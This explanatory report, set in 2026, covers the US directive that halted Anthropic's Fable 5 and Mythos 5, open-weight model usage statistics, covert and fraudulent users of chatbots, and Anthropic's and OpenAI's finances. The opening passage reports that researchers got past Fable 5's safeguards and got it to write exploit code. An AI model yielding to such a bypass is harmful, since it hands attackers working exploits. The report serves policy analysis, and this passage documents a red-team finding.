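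The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every older and weaker model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. That is strong evidence that the bypass did not unlock Mythos's special abilities, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government never published its reasoning.

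The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters restricting their dealings with particular customers, for instance on chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

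The government then let users back in stages, starting with Americans who protect critical systems.

| Users | Lost access | Position by 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Mythos 5) | 12 June | The government approved their return on 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | 12 June | Exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June; controls on both models ended on 30 June |
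| People and firms using Fable 5 directly from Anthropic | 12 June | Access returned worldwide on 1 July |
| Firms using Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft | 12 June | Anthropic promised access as soon as possible, without a date |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones (Mythos 5) | 12 June | On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government |

As part of the settlement, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier interrupts ordinary users more often while they do harmless programming work.

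### What the customers did

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and some customers switched to them. *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a programmer's account of the shutdown, describes moving automated work to Opus 4.8. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

European companies had less to do immediately but more reason to worry about losing access. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Birchall (2026) interviewed Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer. Warner said almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access, and that companies had no ready alternative. UpCloud, a Finnish cloud provider, saw customers begin to treat dependence on American suppliers as a business risk. But in a survey Birchall cites, 43% of British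 organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than keeping AI under national control, and Warner thought most executives still agreed.

The direct damage was probably small, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and few firms could have built much on it. An order covering every Claude model would be far more serious. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and many have built its older models into their daily work.

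### Is early access now a licence?

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group on the right, both conclude that the voluntary programme works as a licensing system. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product is not free to refuse a request in the ordinary sense. Emil Michael has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting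 Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

Some facts support the government's view. The order rules out compulsory licensing, the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step while the framework was unfinished. Few critics say the government should have no such power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The critics object to a power with no public criteria. Anthropic's customers learned about the June directive when the models stopped working, whereas a licensing law would at least state which models need approval and how a company could appeal.

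## Who runs models whose use their developers cannot see?

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. It usually has no records of their use either. Developers that do keep records cannot always tell who is using their models or from where, because some customers lie about their identity or location.

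### Why a download is not a deployment

Download counts are the easiest evidence of open-weight use to find because the sites that distribute models publish them, but a download shows only that somebody copied a file. A programmer may try a model for ten minutes and delete it. A company's test system may download a fresh copy every night, adding 365 downloads a year for a model that no customer uses. But a bank may download a model once and copy it to 200 servers used by thousands of employees. Because download counts can either overstate or understate use, no fixed correction can convert them into numbers of users.

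Researchers can also scan the internet for computers that respond the way common model-running programs do. The machines they find are at least switched on, but scans miss any that aren't open to the internet, and those that are open have often been left that way by mistake. A hospital that keeps its model behind a firewall won't appear. A survey could include that hospital, but the answer would be useful only if the person responding knows which model it runs.

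Traffic at hosting and routing services comes closest to measuring actual use. It covers only people who pay someone else to run the model.

### A hundred trillion tokens

OpenRouter gives programmers one API for many developers' models. It passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and it charges the customer. Only the developer or its cloud partners can run a closed model, but dozens of hosts may compete to run an open-weight one. OpenRouter records the model, the host, the time and the number of tokens.

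*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not see any prompts or answers. They relied on a Google classifier to identify the subject of requests. OpenRouter runs it on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agree to this in return for a discount.

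By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13.0% over the year. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, compared with 5.6 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen and 4.0 trillion for Meta's Llama.

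More than half of the open-weight tokens went to roleplay, meaning interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Programming took 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay because they often have weaker content filters. Roleplay made up only about a third of the use of Chinese open-weight models, while programming and other technical subjects made up 39%.

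Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%, while North America's was below half for most of the period. Regions are based on billing addresses, so if a Singapore company pays for a team in Berlin, the spending counts as Asian. English made up 83% of all tokens and simplified Chinese about 5%, so the rise of Chinese models doesn't mean most of their users were in China.

OpenRouter mainly attracts programmers who want to compare models and switch between them easily. They probably care more about price than a hospital with a yearly contract does. Yet Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But cheaper models are often weaker, so this comparison cannot show how customers would respond if the same model became cheaper. Giveaways also distort the figures. The researchers left xAI out of one comparison because it had offered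 its model for free.

### The same model from different hosts

AI Ping, a Chinese service, also sends requests to competing hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a sample of its open-weight model traffic from the last quarter of 2025. The most used of 16 model families received 32.0% of requests, and the top five together received 87.4%.

Those figures understate how much depends on one developer. Li and colleagues count some DeepSeek versions as separate families, and the top two families, which together received 57.3% of requests, were both DeepSeek's. The team works for the company behind AI Ping and warns that its sample does not measure market shares.

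A model's availability was a poor guide to its use. Many hosts offered QwQ-32B, an older Qwen model, but it received few requests. Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, kept a substantial share after newer Qwen models came out. Li and colleagues think companies may keep a version they have already tested with their own software. A developer that finds a fault in an old open-weight model can publish a better one but cannot make anybody switch.

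Hosts also change what they serve. They may compress the weights to save memory, accept only shorter documents or add their own safety filters. Even a developer that learned how many people used its model would not know exactly how the model behaved for them.

### OpenRouter a year later

OpenRouter's traffic has since grown about 35-fold. It handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in late November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026), and 252 trillion in a week a year later, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). The later week's traffic was more than twice the total in the study by Aubakirova and colleagues. The investor Tunguz gives a more recent open-weight share in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

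| | November 2024 to November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | About a third by the end | 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify |
| Chinese share of tokens | 13% on average, open-weight models only | At least 66% in the last full week of November |
| Most used open-weight model | No more than a quarter of open-weight tokens by the end | About 40% of all tokens in the last full week of November |

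The 66% is a minimum because the published country totals cover only the nine most used models. Among those nine, Chinese models processed 166 trillion tokens and American models 14 trillion, which is why etnet reported that Chinese use was 11.9 times American use. Models outside the top nine processed another 72 trillion tokens. If all of them were American, the Chinese lead would be less than two to one.

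The Chinese models' lead is also smaller when measured in requests rather than tokens. In a week in early October, they received about 48% of requests, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). The difference may be partly due to programming agents, which use many tokens per request. Token counts also overstate DeepSeek's share of spending, because its tokens cost so much less.

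Aubakirova and colleagues described a market in which no single open model dominated, but by November 2026 one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was processing 100 trillion tokens a week. More than 40 hosts offer it through OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. When a German firm uses the model through an American host, its tokens count as Chinese usage, although DeepSeek may receive neither the data nor the payment.

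Much more traffic lies outside OpenRouter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) cites a figure of over 40 trillion tokens a day in August for Fireworks, a company that hosts open models. That is over 280 trillion a week from one host, more than OpenRouter handled across all its hosts in a week in late November. Fireworks published the figure when announcing a funding round, so it had an incentive to make its traffic look large.

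### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models of different ages on a common scale. For each open model, it counts the days since the release of the first publicly sold closed model that scored at least as well.

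The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown since because it increases by a day every day until a better open model appears.

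*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Both estimates are based on overall scores, so the gap in a particular skill may be wider or narrower. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are both frontier models under the looser definitions, which reach back about a year, but most open-weight traffic runs on cheaper models. DeepSeek built V4.1 Flash for low cost, so its 100 trillion tokens represent less capable work than the same number from Kimi or Claude would.

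### Customers who hide

Developers learn about covert users mainly by investigating suspicious accounts, and they publish some of what they find. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Cybernews' *Foreign threat actors adopting ChatGPT to bolster “old playbook” of attacks*. The networks included malware writers, people working for governments, and scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most used AI to speed up work they already did.

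Fraudsters use chatbots for writing and administration, much as legitimate businesses do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance and investment scams in which scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. One network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them through their posts about golf. Scam centres also used ChatGPT to manage work schedules, staff and finances, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng AI*.

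OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to recognise scams up to three times as often as to commit them. But OpenAI may recognise a larger share of the protective uses than of the fraudulent ones, because someone who pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine reveals their purpose, while a fraudster's request for a friendly message to a golfer looks harmless. The ratio also doesn't account for the money involved, and one successful scam can cost a victim far more than one warning saves.

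In October 2026 OpenAI reported two state-linked or commercial influence campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One group worked from Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its products. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the evidence pointed to an organisation described as a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, although OpenAI did not formally attribute the campaign. The group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and the local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation.

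The campaign had real effects. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators reported posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news story about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

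OpenAI rated this campaign a five, the second-highest level on its scale of impact and the highest rating it had ever given, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. But the rating covers the whole campaign, and ChatGPT's part was modest. The operators mostly used it to write reports for their superiors. They also asked it to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for, so their reports are weak evidence of what they achieved.

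The other group, apparently in Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in roughly a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The group's social media comments drew little attention. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

The impact of such campaigns is hard to judge even after an investigation. OpenAI once gave an operation a middling impact rating because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

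Many hidden users may do nothing worse than break the terms of service. A student or programmer in a country a developer does not serve may buy access from a reseller with an account elsewhere. The developer then sees one busy customer, and an identity check would identify only the reseller. Usage statistics may omit these people or assign them to the wrong country, which would distort both user counts and national rankings.

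These reports cover only people whom a developer caught. The Russian operators left long accounts of their work in ChatGPT, and Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says this helped expose them. More careful groups may leave less evidence. A rise in the number of banned networks could mean more abuse or better detection. OpenAI also did not disclose how many accounts the October campaigns used.

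### What can be bounded

Hosting records give a minimum for the use of open-weight models. These models processed at least 280 trillion tokens a week in August 2026, if Fireworks' figure is right and nearly all of its traffic is open-weight. Adding OpenRouter's traffic would count some requests twice, because hosts receive some of their requests through OpenRouter.

No comparable maximum exists, but hardware limits who can run the largest models privately. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Its weights need 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or 550 at half a byte. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Ergo's private operators are therefore mostly organisations that own or rent data-centre machines. Small models have no such limit. Their share of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic fell in 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that their total use may have grown,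 since they are the models people most often run themselves.

For covert users, the number caught is likewise only a minimum. Comparing two independent searches could give a rough total. Suppose OpenAI found 20 influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, and an outside team found ten, five of which OpenAI had also found. That would suggest OpenAI catches about half, so there would be around 40 campaigns in all. The estimate would be too low if the investigators shared leads or if both tended to find the careless groups. It would also leave out any group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer could look for it.

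## Who makes money from frontier AI, and who pays for it?

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from leaks and from what the companies chose to announce. Anthropic then filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as a company must before selling shares to the public. OpenAI remains private, so its figures still come from leaked documents and investor presentations.

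Customers now pay nearly all of Anthropic's running costs but less than half of OpenAI's, and investors cover the rest. Much of what both developers spend goes to cloud companies and chip makers, which earn money whether or not the developers make a profit.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to*. Its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue, was $693 million. Its net loss, which also counts items such as interest and changes in the value of its debts, was $80.7 billion. The table adds third-quarter figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Boran, *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*.

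| $ billion, 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Charge for convertible notes and similar instruments | 72.4 | about 22 | 94.3 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104 |

Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier, they cost twice the company's revenue.

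Anthropic has since made its first operating profit, $974 million in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blames the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. According to Boran, the short-notice capacity cost $5 billion. The third quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

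### Why a rising valuation counts as a loss

Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares instead of cash repayment. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Suppose Amazon lent Anthropic $1,000 at the higher of those prices, $5.05 a share. Amazon can convert the loan into 198 shares, which are worth about $16,400 at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt until Amazon converts it, so Anthropic has to record the extra $15,400 as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

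Boran calls the resulting figure almost useless as a guide to how the business is doing. It is a poor guide to the company's cash, but the charge reflects a real cost to other shareholders. Amazon gets shares for $1,000 that would cost a new investor $16,400, and each share it receives reduces the other shareholders' stakes in the company.

Anthropic may report more charges like the $72.4 billion one, although Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) describe it as a one-time charge in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Similar charges came to $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Amazon has converted only some of its notes, and converting the rest would give it about 1.5 billion more shares. If Anthropic still has to revalue those notes, each $1 rise in its share price would add about $1.5 billion to its reported losses.

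The notes do not explain quite everything. Another $7.6 billion of the first-half loss came from other items outside the operating result.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Comparing $10.9 billion with Anthropic's $567 million understates the difference, because only Anthropic's figure includes the shares given to employees as part of their pay. At OpenAI, those shares were worth another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

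| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result without share-based pay | −$10.9 billion (−109% of revenue) | about +$2.6 billion (+15%) |
| Operating result with share-based pay | about −$13.5 billion (−135%) | −$0.6 billion (−3%) |

Anthropic's 15% also leaves out the donation charges, which makes the company look slightly better in the middle row, but the gap is far too large for this to matter.

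Leaked accounts for 2025 give a better idea of where OpenAI's money goes. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports revenue of $13.07 billion and a "cost of revenue" of $7.5 billion, most of it probably for running the models. On these figures, OpenAI's products brought in $5.6 billion more than they cost to provide. But OpenAI also spent $19.18 billion on research and development and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. It could not simply stop the research to become profitable, because its customers can move to a rival with a better model.

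OpenAI's net loss that year was nearly $39 billion, again swollen by a change in valuation. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Jacobs considers the loss without the valuation change, about $8 billion, a better measure of the business, but it can't be, because other gains outside the business must have offset part of the operating loss.

### A dollar sold through a cloud

The two companies' revenues are also hard to compare because many customers buy Claude through a cloud company's marketplace. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales this way, 47% of its revenue, and paid roughly $351 million in fees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate of about 16 cents per dollar, Amazon would keep about 3 of the 20 cents that the software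 firm in the insurance example pays for each claim.

Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and the 16 cents the cloud keeps as a marketing cost. It argues that it is the seller because it sets the price and delivers the service. A company that treated the cloud as the seller would book only the 84 cents it received. The table shows both methods for a dollar of sales, assuming Anthropic's other costs are 80 cents.

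| | Booking the whole dollar | Booking only the developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 | $0.84 |
| Fee to the cloud company | $0.16 | Already deducted |
| Other costs | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Profit | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The choice changes reported revenue and profit margin, but not profit. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. If OpenAI books only its own share of what Microsoft sells, its complaint about the comparison is fair, though Anthropic's method is established.

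The adjustment may have grown. Marketplace sales in the first half of 2026 were about $7.8 billion, or 48% of revenue, and Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, they kept at least 35 cents of each dollar of marketplace sales. Some of it went to other partners, so the rate may be lower, but the 16-cent figure could well be out of date.

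Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would still exceed OpenAI's after subtracting marketplace fees, even at the highest fee rate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the marketplaces accounted for 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, which implies about 40% in the third quarter, or $6.8 billion. Subtracting fees of 16 to 35 cents per dollar of those sales would cut Anthropic's revenue for that quarter from $17 billion to between $14.6 billion and $15.9 billion.

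### What the hosts and chip makers earn

Fees are only a small part of what Anthropic pays the cloud companies. Regardless of how much computing capacity it uses, it has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 (an average of about $17 billion a year) and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 (about $11 billion a year). OpenAI similarly depends on its host, Microsoft. In 2025, $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research spending went to Microsoft, equal to 81% of OpenAI's revenue from customers.

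Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and some run until 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at last quarter's level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over a year, which would not cover even these bills. Some contracts are flexible, such as its deal with SpaceX, which Anthropic can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a developer that misjudges the growth of demand by one year could go bankrupt.

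Cloud companies have to buy chips and build data centres to earn this income, so it is not all profit. Amazon still reported an operating profit of $11.4 billion for AWS on sales of $33.0 billion in the quarter to September 2025, although those figures cover all AWS services. Chip makers can keep a larger share of their revenue. Nvidia reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or 56 cents per dollar. That quarterly profit was nearly as large as Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

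### Suppliers that are also investors

Some of the money that developers pay their suppliers originally came from those suppliers. Google, for example, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. Anthropic can spend that money on Google's computers, and Google then records it as revenue. If Anthropic's growth leads investors to value it more highly, Google's stake gains value too. Critics call such arrangements circular financing.

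The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that AMD paid $2.5 billion of this early, when Anthropic listed, and that Google's $10 billion purchase also counts toward money it had already promised. The two purchases therefore gave Anthropic $12.5 billion sooner but did not increase the total available to it.

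The main worry about circular deals is that they make demand look stronger than it is. If a supplier lends a customer $10 billion and the customer spends it all with the supplier, the supplier's sales rise by $10 billion even though nobody else has bought anything. Anthropic's position is different because its customers paid it $33.2 billion in nine months. Most of its new capital also came from sources other than its suppliers. Of the $119.5 billion total, $26 billion came from shares it sold privately to seven chip and cloud companies in November, according to Anthropic (2026).

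A supplier's ordinary investment in a customer can also make sense for both sides. A chip maker that expects AI to grow may profit by helping a customer expand sooner. But investing in a customer concentrates the supplier's risk. If demand for Claude fell, Google would lose fees on sales and might struggle to collect rent for its computers, while its shares in Anthropic would also lose value.

Such stakes also affect the cloud companies' reported profits. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon's holdings in private companies gained $62.9 billion on its books between January and September 2026, mostly because of Anthropic. A rise in Anthropic's valuation can therefore lead to a reported profit at Amazon and a reported loss at Anthropic, without any money changing hands.

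### Who owned Anthropic when it listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon and Google were the largest disclosed outside owners, and both had paid far less per share than the listing price.

| Owner | Stake at listing | Value at $83 a share | Votes on general matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | About $161 billion | None |
| Google | 13.4% | About $147 billion | None |
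| Seven co-founders | About 1.8% each, 13% together | About $20 billion each | 50.1% through a joint share, plus 1.6% each |

Investment funds, staff and the public own most of the rest. The prospectus does not name most holders with less than 5%, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* collects press reports of stakes worth $17 billion for ICONIQ Capital, $14 billion for Menlo Ventures and $7 billion for Spark Capital. These values may be based on earlier share prices. The National cites a private-share marketplace's estimate that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in stock.

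Published figures for each Anthropic founder's stake range from 1.4% to 3.2%, depending on which shares are counted in the total. Each founder has about 240 million shares. That is 3.2% of the Class A shares, which the public can buy, about 1.8% of all existing shares, and about 1.4% if the total also includes shares that Anthropic may yet have to issue, for instance to employees with options or to Amazon for its remaining notes. Some reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion because they included these potential shares, while its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

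### How the founders hold most of the votes

Anthropic issued several classes of share to separate ownership from control. Class A shares carry a claim on profits and a vote. Class N shares, which Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold, carry the same claim but no vote on general matters. A single Class F share belongs to a company that the seven founders set up. It has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote. All the Class A shares together have the other 49.9%.

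Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share. Each also owns 3.2% of the Class A shares, which carries another 1.6% of the total vote (3.2% × 49.9%). If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the vote, compared with about 22% without the joint share.

Even so, the founders cannot choose the whole board, because the general vote elects only three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees appoint their own successors, elects the other four. Anthropic says the arrangement protects its purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It also warns investors that replacing directors and managers may be difficult, and that shareholders could miss a chance to sell to a buyer offering more than the market price.

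Amazon and Google therefore own more than a quarter of the company but have no vote on such matters. They still have some leverage, since their contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that merely having these rights is not evidence that either company has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Why paper wealth is not profit

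Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, closed at $97.17, and ended the second day at $88.91. Within days they had fallen below $83, according to Mint. A founder with 240 million shares could have lost nearly $8 billion on paper in that time, even if Anthropic kept all its customers, because those shares were worth $27.6 billion at the peak and $19.9 billion at the offer price.

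Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million before tax and fees. No other existing owners sold shares in it. Other insiders could sell about 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, on the market from the first day. Money from these sales goes to the sellers, while Anthropic received about $117.6 billion, before fees, from the new shares it issued.

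This money comes from investors who expect profits later, and doesn't count as revenue or profit for Anthropic. Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion between them for stakes worth $308 billion at the offer price. They can't spend the gain of nearly $260 billion unless they sell, and selling such large stakes quickly would probably push the price down.

OpenAI's valuation has also risen despite its losses. It raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). That $11 billion would cover about one more quarter of losses as large as the most recent quarter's.

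### Do integrators and business customers earn more?

An integrator's profit depends partly on how much of its revenue it spends on models. The software firm in the insurance example charges $2 a claim and pays 20 cents for Claude, which leaves $1.80 for other expenses such as programmers and sales staff. A firm that sells a programming agent for a fixed monthly fee can lose money on heavy users, for example when a customer pays $100 and the agent uses $130 worth of tokens. Few integrators publish separate margins for their AI products, so it is hard to know how many are in each position.

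Cheaper models should help integrators. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that money stayed with its customers. OpenAI has also cut prices to win business customers from Anthropic. How long integrators keep the saving depends on their competitors. If two firms sell similar claims assistants and both pay less for the model, one is likely to lower its price to take the other's customers.

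The same competition makes it hard to tell whether AI pays off for the businesses that use it. Suppose the assistant costs an insurer $2 per claim and saves $10 of a claims handler's time. If only one insurer had it, that insurer would earn $8 more per claim. Once all insurers have it, they may compete by lowering premiums until the $8 goes to policyholders. Profits at firms that use AI could then stay flat even though the software worked well.

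The available evidence does not show that buying AI generally makes a firm more profitable. The French data show no productivity advantage for firms that bought their AI, but they do not measure profit, and they cover several kinds of AI. The improvements Anthropic's customers described in interviews are encouraging but do not show that the gain exceeded the cost.

Customers' spending suggests that many expect a return, though companies may also spend because they fear falling behind or haven't yet checked the results. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Jacobs reports that some business customers have begun to object to paying by the token and to ask for clearer evidence of returns.

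### What free users gain

Economists estimate consumer surplus, such as the value of a free chatbot to its users, by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the service. A researcher might offer one group $20 to give up AI chatbots for a month, another group $50 and another $100. The share who refuse each sum shows how the value varies between users, and the researcher can work out an average from it. In some experiments the researcher pays a few participants to give up the service, so that people have a reason to answer honestly.

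Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this approach to estimate what generative AI is worth to consumers in the United States. They found that users would want about $98 on average to give it up for a month. Multiplying that by 12 months and 82 million adult users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was $3.7 billion.

The estimate depends on how the question is worded. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and a few users who say they would want thousands of dollars can raise the average a lot. Giving up all generative AI is also a much bigger sacrifice than giving up one chatbot when a free rival is available, so the $97 billion is a poor measure of the value of any single company's product. It also doesn't subtract losses to other people, such as victims of scams that a chatbot helped to write.

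The figure is also too old to describe 2026. Models have improved since 2024 and many more people use them, which should have raised the total, but newer users may value chatbots less than early enthusiasts did. Multiplying $98 by today's number of users would therefore be unreliable. Applying it to other countries would be even less reliable, because the sum a person would accept depends heavily on income.

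### Who pays

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI had 50 million subscribers earlier in the year, when it reported 900 million weekly users.

Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Customers who pay by usage, most of them businesses, provided $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, while subscriptions provided $789 million. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Businesses pass some of these costs on to their own customers, so a tenant who has never heard of Claude may contribute to its revenue through a home insurance premium.

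OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 and expects them to improve its margins. How much revenue the ads bring in is not yet clear. Advertising would let OpenAI make money from free users' attention, and would give it a reason to keep them in the app for longer.

Investors cover the costs that customers' payments don't. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received from customers, excluding share-based pay, and covered the other $1.09 with money it had raised. Free users benefit because investors are paying part of the cost of their answers in the hope of later profits. Paying customers also benefit if competition for market share is keeping prices below what developers will eventually need to charge.

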